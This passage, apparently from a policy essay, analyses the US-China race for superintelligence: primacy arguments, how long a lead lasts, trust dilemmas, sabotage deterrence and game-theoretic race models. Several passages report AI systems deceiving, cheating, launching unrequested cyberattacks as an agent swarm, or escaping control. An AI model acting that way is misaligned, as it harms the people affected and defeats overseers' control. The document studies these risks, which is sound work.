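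Aschenbrenner answers that AI will do this work too. He expects robots to automate labour and thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. But on this view the decisive moment comes some years after the best model appears, so the lead has to last until then.

A state could even lose power as AGI develops. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence. Advocates of primacy usually consider only the gains. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one possible drawback, that an American monopoly on superintelligence would make many other countries uneasy and raise doubts about whether Washington would use it responsibly. If those countries were allies, the United States could gain a better model but lose some of the help that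 makes it powerful now.

### How long a lead would last

People who expect a lead in AI to last usually argue that an intelligence explosion would widen it. The best objection is that rivals have been good at copying.

Much of the evidence that a lead in AI is hard to keep comes from advocates of primacy. Mahmood reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, take an average of three months to catch up with the frontier. He also thinks no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best model. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Senate that Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay "right on our heels" (Chhabra, 2025). Aschenbrenner believes someone could pass on the key recipes for AGI in a one-hour call.

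Advocates reply that a rival who copies a model doesn't get the chips, the data centres or the people who will build the next one. Copying it three months later might also be too late if the leader's systems were improving quickly enough. Some kinds of copying can be prevented, too. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories locked down, and Mahmood wants tighter controls on chips and cloud computing. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that a state has to act to secure a lasting advantage, whereas the argument needs that advantage to follow from getting there first.

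Kritik Bakis treats the difficulty of catching up as one of three unknowns, along with whether AI reaches superintelligence and whether China is racing to the frontier. They make eight possible worlds. In the four that have superintelligence, the recommended American strategy varies a lot:

| Catching up | China | American strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls to the limit, and work with China on loss of control |
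| Hard | Not racing | Protect the frontier and slow development so that safety can keep up |
| Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare the country for AI-enabled attacks |
| Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block others or build defences, with a stronger case for holding back |

The case for an all-out race is strongest when catching up is hard and China is racing. Even then, according to the essay, an agreement on mutual restraint is plausible, though fragile.

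If a lead is temporary, its value depends on what the leader does before it ends. The leader could try to stop others from reaching the frontier, which might mean a war. It could spend the time on its own defences and those of its allies. Or it could bargain, as Aschenbrenner recommends. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation. But China would have to believe it had lost, because if it expected to catch up in three months, it would do better to wait.

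Fast copying also means that the leader loses less by slowing down. *America First*, a Substack essay that calls its argument speculation, suggests that if foreign laboratories depend heavily on the public capabilities of American models, American companies could slow down together and keep their lead, because their imitators would slow down too. The essay proposes measuring how much of each foreign release is "downstream" of American models. A high figure would undermine the claim that any American delay benefits China.

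### Why it matters who leads

Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but one with superintelligence could use robots programmed to obey and AI systems that assessed every citizen for signs of dissent. He admits he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions but points to its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. He wants power to stay in societies that can correct their mistakes because, he says, he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case doesn't rest on America having better ones.

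Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a different reason for seeking primacy. He told a House committee that AI systems are "a reflection of the societies that build them", and that those built in democracies will lead to better technology for everyone (Clark, 2025).

Amodei worries about both safety and power. In the September passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He says Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and if they got past those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. If he is right about the alignment risks, slowing down too much wouldn't make the world safer, because the less careful developer would lead. But in the same essay, Amodei acknowledges that AI systems have misbehaved in tests across the industry, including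 at Anthropic. The difference in care between the two countries is a matter of degree, and he would need evidence about Chinese laboratories to show that it is large.

The best objection to this premise is that, if true, it might also be a reason not to seek primacy. Fearon compares some forecasts about AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AGI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because no system of accountability could be secure enough to trust even one's own government with such powers. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition.

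Supporters of American primacy can answer that the choice is between imperfect governments. Elections and independent courts might fail to restrain an American president with superintelligence, but China's leader would face neither. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead, provided the effort to gain it leaves those restraints in place.

### Whether speed secures the lead

Mahmood wants to widen the American lead by deregulating AI infrastructure. He is particularly worried about slow permits for energy projects, and Aschenbrenner's figures help explain why. In a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while the largest future data centre might need 100 gigawatts. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a common objection to American safety laws, that China will "jump ahead" if America slows itself down, is "absolutely correct". Leavy (2026),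 in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the same objection to Amodei's own plan.

None of this shows how much a small delay would matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. If the time gained grows with the logarithm of computing power, a safety rule that used a tenth of a lab's computing power would set the lab back roughly two to five weeks.

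That is a lot compared with the actual lead in models, which seems to be a matter of months, though it would be little compared with a lead of a year or two. A few weeks could also matter far more during an intelligence explosion than they do now.

Security and chip controls may also deserve more attention than speed. Aschenbrenner thinks weak security makes it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories and would give away America's entire advantage in algorithms. Faster progress at a poorly secured laboratory therefore speeds up China as well. Anthropic describes America's task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage", above all by not making it easier for China to catch up. Preventing theft and enforcing chip controls raise the chance of staying ahead without requiring anyone to train a model sooner.

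### What a lead buys for safety

Aschenbrenner also argues for primacy on safety grounds, because "every month of lead" gives the leader more room for caution. The leader can use part of its lead to delay for, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or to move much of its computing power from building stronger systems to learning how to control them. He expects that America would "almost certainly race" if its lead were only two months.

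According to Bauschard, Amodei argues in a September 2026 essay that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

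He wants researchers to use the extra time to study current models, which can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and learn how such behaviour arises. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

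The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks this is far too little. He argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The value of a short lead depends largely on how safety research progresses. Even a short lead is useful if every month of study lowers the risk a little, but if safety depends on a discovery ten years away, a leader could use up its whole lead and be hardly any safer.

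How the leader got ahead also matters. Suppose that America and China would both reach dangerous AI in 24 months, and that America speeds up and gets there in 18. It can then stop for six months and still be level with China, but it has no more time in total than if it had never sped up. It does get six months to study more advanced systems, which is a real gain on Amodei's reasoning. But if China copies the American advances and arrives in month 21, the six months shrink to three, and everyone else has three fewer months to prepare. If America instead used export controls to delay China by six months, it would have the same lead without bringing the danger closer.

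### Whether China would stop

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". If a lead of a few months could decide everything, each side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would expect the other to do the same. He argues that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because both sides kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. Amodei also thinks it is rational for both countries to keep developing AI unless there is very strong evidence of danger.

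However, the claim that China will not stop is ambiguous. China very plausibly wouldn't stop by itself while America went on, but it is much less certain that China would refuse if both had to stop, particularly as no public document up to 2025 showed that Beijing had a crash programme for superintelligence. The law professor Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but that the United States could use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

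This is a problem for Amodei, whose plan ends with global coordination but is meant to preserve the American lead throughout. His language may not help either. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative portrayals of adversaries made the public more resistant to cooperation, though the study did not cover political leaders, who would make any deal.

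Mahmood unintentionally gives a reason for more optimism. He wants to require foreign adversaries to prove through technical verification that they are not using AI to threaten American lives. If that is feasible, inspectors could presumably also check compliance with some limits on development. Such checks would not fully answer Aschenbrenner, since inspectors may discover a crash programme too late to stop it.

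Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume research only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This fallback is close to Amodei's rule.

### The missing premise for primacy at any cost

The five premises support seeking a lead only under some conditions. They give a state reason to value being ahead and to count delay as a drawback, but they don't show that every delay does more harm than good. The case for seeking primacy unconditionally needs a sixth premise, that any safety measure which slows the leader does more harm by helping the rival than it prevents.

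Suppose that skipping a safety test raises America's chance of leading from 70 to 75 percent, but also raises the chance that a leading America loses control of its systems from 5 to 15 percent. The chance that America both leads and stays in control then falls from 66.5 to about 64 percent, so even someone who cared only about American power should run the test.

The sixth premise would be true if control were so easy that tests prevented almost nothing, or if every day of delay carried a large enough risk of permanent defeat, but the leading advocates believe neither. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" and would accept a six-month delay. Mahmood rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism", but he warns of large-scale malfunctions and wants government agencies to arrange independent tests of frontier models. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside the companies. He insists that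 authoritarian states must not build AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, an exception that doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

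## The argument that primacy at any cost defeats itself

Several critics of racing argue that it is a bad idea even if its advocates are right about how powerful AI could become. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a country that lost control of it would be helpless, rivals would have good reason to stop any other country from building it, and whoever commanded it could overpower their own government.

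In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base the argument on two assumptions borrowed from advocates of a race, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner. One is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, know about this advantage, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption or take a position on how likely loss of control is. They claim only that the assumptions used to justify a race are also reasons to fear one.

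The argument applies only if the first builder could dominate other states. Its military power would have to increase too suddenly for rivals to match, and by enough to defeat their nuclear deterrents. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to build their own systems or interfere. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a government that only wants better chips, more robots and a general technological edge over China. Katzke and Futerman took that to be the dominant goal in Washington when they wrote.

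### Haste and loss of control

A race could leave a state unable to reliably control its AI, in which case it wouldn't really have a lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control worse and more likely. Loss of control is worse because a system that can beat the world's armies can also beat its owner's. It is more likely because the system would have to outclass every other advanced AI as well as every army, which probably requires extremely fast improvement, perhaps an intelligence explosion. Control methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next, and there would be hardly any time to invent new ones.

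Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why safety research can't solve this problem alone. A developer's "safety range" extends up to the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the highest level it has built. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays below the top of the range. Tests can show how close the two are, but a bad result is useful only if someone can stop. A government committed to primacy at any cost has given up that ability in advance, so most of the tests it pays for are wasted.

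Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their work, before a more dangerous one replaces it. By the time the racing developer reaches any given level of capability, it has done less safety work than a slower developer would have.

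Advocates of primacy can reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to do some of the research, so slowing AI progress would also slow safety research. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still struggle to fix them, which he attributes to a lack of understanding. As a precedent for careful progress, he cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some genetic engineering agreed to resume it under graded levels of containment.

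The advocates' reply is a good argument against a long pause with only weak models to study. It is much less convincing against slower development, because a slower developer eventually gets the same advanced models and has longer to study each one. How much the extra time helps depends on how hard control turns out to be. If control is easy, haste does little harm, and if it is impossible on any realistic schedule, a slower race ends badly too. Haste matters most if control is hard but achievable.

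Officials may go ahead even when they know the odds are poor. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that leaders in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Rendall and colleagues add that even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious developer decides for everybody.

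Some of the dangers have no technical solution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse by whoever controls an obedient system, a series of disruptions that together break down a society, and a gradual transfer of power to machines because each company or agency finds it convenient. Dealing with these takes laws, treaties and public debate, which more computing power can't speed up much. A race would give the public less time to respond and, because it encourages secrecy, less information.

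### A reason to strike or steal

A country that races may also provoke the war or sabotage that ends its lead. Katzke and Futerman explain this with the logic of nuclear deterrence. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive for a first nuclear strike by prioritising weapons that could survive one. A superintelligence able to find and destroy such weapons would restore that incentive. The threatened state would have to act before the system was finished, because afterwards it would have no deterrent. It might believe, perhaps wrongly, that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories could be kept limited, and that belief would make an attack more likely.

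Katzke and Futerman argue that better security for the leader's project would only replace one danger with another. A rival that can steal the research keeps pace, and the lead disappears, while a rival that can't steal it has more reason to attack. Moving all the work to one heavily guarded site would make theft harder but also give the rival a single target.

They consider three ways for the leader to escape and reject them all:

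- The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the leader has no reason to hurry.
- The leader might hide its project. But the project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers.
- The rival might expect to win, and so have no wish to start a war. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

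However, a rival would have more options than theft or attack. If it couldn't steal all the research, it could bargain, threaten, find allies, or steal enough to stay only a little behind. It would also fear that an attack would bring retaliation, possibly nuclear.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but doubt that it would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or see that an attack would probably not end the other side's programme. It is also hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. The risk would rise if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. After all, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan is another danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

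War could also start without anyone planning to stop superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could help militaries find nuclear submarines and launchers. Governments that believed this, even wrongly, might keep their weapons closer to launch and react to ambiguous warnings. War seems more likely to start this way than through a deliberate strike on a data centre, since nobody involved has to believe in superintelligence.

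James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage, and he expects nuclear deterrents to survive it. If he is right, a rival has much less reason to attack, but the leader also has much less to win. Advocates of racing therefore can't assume both that the leader will gain an overwhelming advantage and that its rival will do nothing to stop it.

### Power at home

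The last condition is accountable use. Katzke and Futerman note that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country as the country had over its rivals. A coup would become far easier unless the builders had made the system put the constitution above its operator. Working out how to do that takes law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and people racing in secret would have little time for any of these.

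Rendall and colleagues argue, against Aschenbrenner, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could give a dictator in Washington the same lasting power that he fears a dictator in Beijing would gain. Aschenbrenner's plan also relies on the American government using its lead to make AI safe, but they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

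Of the three arguments, this is the weakest against racing in particular. A government that built superintelligence slowly would also acquire enormous power, and racing adds only haste and secrecy. The loss of accountability would defeat the purpose only for people who want an American lead in order to protect democracy. They could insist on supervision by Congress and the courts, even where this takes time, but they would then be defending conditional primacy.

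### What dropping the rules would have to achieve

Abiri's article is more about regulation than superintelligence, so much of it applies even if AI never gives anyone world domination. He argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight. This is the same view as primacy at any cost. Abiri thinks it relies on three false assumptions.

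The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Against this, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Catching up also became cheaper. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later.

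These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and they probably exaggerate how close the two countries were. A test can't show much difference between the best models when they all score near the top. Chatbot users can also like two models equally well when one is much better at research. But the figures fit the other evidence that a lead in models is hard to keep.

Abiri also disputes the assumption that safety rules slow developers enough to matter. Much of his evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but they don't compare it with having no regulation,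 which is the comparison advocates of deregulation want. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

One of his examples helps the other side. To show that China also regulates AI, he mentions that its regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. A delay that long could use up most or all of a lead measured in months.

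Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a better reason to think that safety measures cause little delay. He estimates that a rule that took a tenth of a laboratory's computing power would delay it by two to five weeks. On the same assumptions, a rule that took one percent would delay it by two or three days, and one that took half would delay it by roughly four to seven months.

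If most safety rules cause little delay, a country can race and still test its systems, so the critics are wrong to suppose that it must choose between racing and taking care. This is a strong answer to the claim that all racing defeats itself, but it doesn't support primacy at any cost, because a government has no reason to refuse a precaution that takes three days. Alexander's estimate also covers only the computing power that a rule uses. It leaves out the time needed to fix any serious fault that a test finds, which could be a week or several years.

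The third assumption is that a country gains more security by arriving first than it loses by deploying hastily. Abiri expects unguarded AI to increase disinformation and cyberattacks at first, then to help people develop biological weapons, and finally to produce systems that nobody can control. The leader's own models would add to these threats once others had copied them. If a model that could help design a pathogen leaked after three months, the leader would face a permanent new danger in exchange for a three-month advantage. A country that expects its rivals to catch up quickly should therefore be especially careful about what it builds.

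### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Rousseau's stag hunt has the same structure. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Someone who saw the competition that way could accept all these dangers and still think that a country has to race.

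Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in stages, starting from what they take to be the advocates' view. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of the two states. Higher numbers are better, and their order matters more than their size.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
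| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman's version | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the dangers of a race makes the outcome worse, but a selfish state should still race as long as racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3. Its best choice changes in the next row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would dominate. Their doubt may be reasonable, but an advocate of racing who believes in decisive advantage won't accept it.

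Katzke and Futerman keep the advocates' assumption. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma because they think war, loss of control and upheaval at home would make racing bad even for a state whose rival was holding back. This is less obvious than they suggest. If its rival held back, a state could take its time, which would remove much of the danger that comes from haste. It might therefore be tempted to cheat on an agreement by building superintelligence slowly and carefully in secret.

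If the race is a trust dilemma, whether a state should hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, it should hold back if it thinks that chance is more than one in nine. With the last set of numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the threshold is one in three. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even quite imperfect evidence of the other side's restraint could be enough.

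But a score of 0 for holding back alone is surprisingly mild for a state that expects its rival to dominate it forever. If holding back alone scores minus 20 and Katzke and Futerman's other numbers stay the same, the state needs to be at least 72 percent sure that its rival will also hold back. If a race is nearly as bad as domination, and scores minus 19, the required confidence falls back to one in nine. The case for restraint therefore depends on how bad a race would be compared with defeat, and people who agree about the structure of the game can still disagree about that.

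Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building superintelligence is rational. Suppose the American government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the United States. If the government considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it should build. But if a treaty could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, it should sign.

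Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races signals to its rival that restraint is hopeless, so a government that races because it expects a race may cause one. They didn't think a real race was under way in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the United States let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a state in a race for survival would be unlikely to do.

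### Transparency and security

States that want to trust each other need evidence, but providing it can be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call this the trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to know whether a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat that state. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles will also see what other weapons are there.

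Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that the trade-off is easiest to manage when outsiders can readily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology hasn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would come much closer to meeting them. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. Governments could keep the computers that train such a system away from their military ones, so inspectors wouldn't have to go near secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in the chips could provide further evidence.

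Verification is difficult because a superintelligence project may look much like an ordinary business. The companies that train the most powerful models also sell them, and inspectors might have to decide whether a huge data centre was working on next year's product or on something forbidden. Algorithms are even harder to monitor, since a better training method can fit on a laptop. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Verification may therefore work for some years and then stop working.

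This is a serious problem for a permanent ban but a smaller one for a temporary slowdown. How serious it is also depends on how much trust is needed. Satellite pictures and a few informants might persuade a government that the other side is about 11 percent likely to hold back, but they are much less likely to persuade it that the chance is 72 percent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way for states to restrain each other without trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects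 this, none should think the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says the three see superintelligence as inescapably a matter of national security.

One reason Katzke and Futerman give for not racing is that a rival might attack a superintelligence project. MAIM relies on fear of that attack, so Hendrycks and his co-authors want everyone to know in advance that a rival will attack any such project.

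The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is obvious. A state practising MAIM has to strike first, while its rival's project is still being built, and judge from the outside when that project has become too dangerous. If it strikes too early, it starts a conflict over an ordinary data centre, and if it waits too long, it may no longer be able to strike.

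The research organisation RAND published *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a critique of MAIM by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it among several works that discuss MAIM's limitations and why it may be unstable, and they also identify problems with MAIM themselves.

One objection is that the milder forms of sabotage may not work. Critics note that even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and a major AI project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. A state that couldn't sabotage the project quietly would have only missile strikes left. It might also strike the wrong place if it mistakenly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there.

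Another problem is that deterrence works only on people who know about it. Every important government has to believe that others take superintelligence seriously enough to attack an advanced project. That is a lot to expect if, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Bombing data centres also would not stop progress in algorithms and chips, so the smallest project worth attacking would keep getting smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow AI down for a while but not halt it permanently.

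MAIM could even make AI more dangerous. States sabotaging each other would want systems good at defeating human enemies, and training for that might encourage AI to seek power. On the other hand, a few quieter years would give safety researchers time to work and governments time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war, and they leave open whether anyone should try MAIM.

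In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had designed a system for it, so it is more useful to look for measures that make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is less convincing against those who would compare it with an agreement, because states that can agree on stabilising measures might also be able to agree to limit what they build.

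### A careful leader and a careless one

Supporters of primacy also answer that somebody will build superintelligence, so it had better be somebody careful. Dario Amodei's worry about Chinese projects is an example. Abiri replies that building it first doesn't keep careless people from getting the technology, because others can copy a safe model and remove its safeguards. He is right about models that leak or that companies publish. His reply is weaker if the leader can keep its model secure, or if it uses the model to protect itself before copies spread.

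The critics are right that an advocate of primacy can't cite the enormous power of superintelligence as a reason to hurry and then ignore that power when considering what would happen if the leader lost control of it. That would be inconsistent however likely or unlikely loss of control is. This refutes the claim that no safety measure is ever worth a delay, but it doesn't show that a careful country should stop trying to stay ahead of a careless one.

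Whether the United States should cut corners to reach superintelligence first depends on the size of the risks. Suppose that if it takes care, it has a 60 percent chance of being first and, if it is first, a 5 percent chance of losing control. If China is first, its chance of losing control is 30 percent. The total risk of losing control is then 15 percent. Now suppose that cutting corners raises the United States' chance of being first to 80 percent but doubles its own risk to 10 percent. The total falls to 14 percent, so cutting corners is slightly safer. But if China responds by hurrying and its risk rises to 40 percent, the total becomes 16 percent and cutting corners is a mistake.

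These numbers are invented, and they leave out war and domination, but they show how easily the answer can change. Nobody has reliable figures for how much haste adds to the risk, how careful Chinese developers are, or how much an American sprint would speed them up.

A country that learns how to keep AI under control can also reduce the risk by sharing its methods, which requires neither inspections nor trust. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it should, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example above, if American safety methods cut China's risk from 30 to 20 percent, the total risk would be 11 percent with a careful United States and 12 percent with one that cut corners.

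## What mathematical models of the race show

A mathematical model starts from assumptions, as an example with invented probabilities does, but it also works out how careful each competitor will choose to be when its rivals are choosing too. Researchers have built several such models of the AI race, and their results differ more than one might expect.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model that most later modelling papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level,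 and otherwise causes a disaster.

For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.5, and everyone then faces a 50 percent chance of disaster.

The teams' motives depend on enmity, written *e*, which is how bad a team considers a rival's win. A team's own safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who wins. At an enmity of 1, a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red" taken literally.

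The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* equal teams is one case in *n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety, *s* = 1.

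With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, both choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 percent. With only the original two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero. A larger *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more to who wins and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Disaster is usually more likely when the teams know who is ahead. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

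| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. Either situation can be the more dangerous one, as the third row shows. Adding teams can slightly reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that takes risks.

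The case where all capabilities are known is the most relevant to primacy. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1. This supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives its holder room for caution. But halving the enmity raises the safety level as much as doubling the lead, and it doesn't require anyone to go faster.

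The rule that the highest score always wins is extreme, because even a tiny lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) replaces it with a rule under which a better score only improves the odds of winning. In its model with two competitors, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. When small leads matter less, competitors who learn that they are far apart tend to relax, and this outweighs the danger from those who learn that they are close. Publishing who is ahead is therefore less worrying if luck and unforeseen discoveries are expected to shape AI progress.

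Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. Laggards cut more corners than capable leaders, and every competitor is tempted to rely on the others' safety work. A state's lead protects it less if the runner-up's system can also escape control.

### One precaution, worked through

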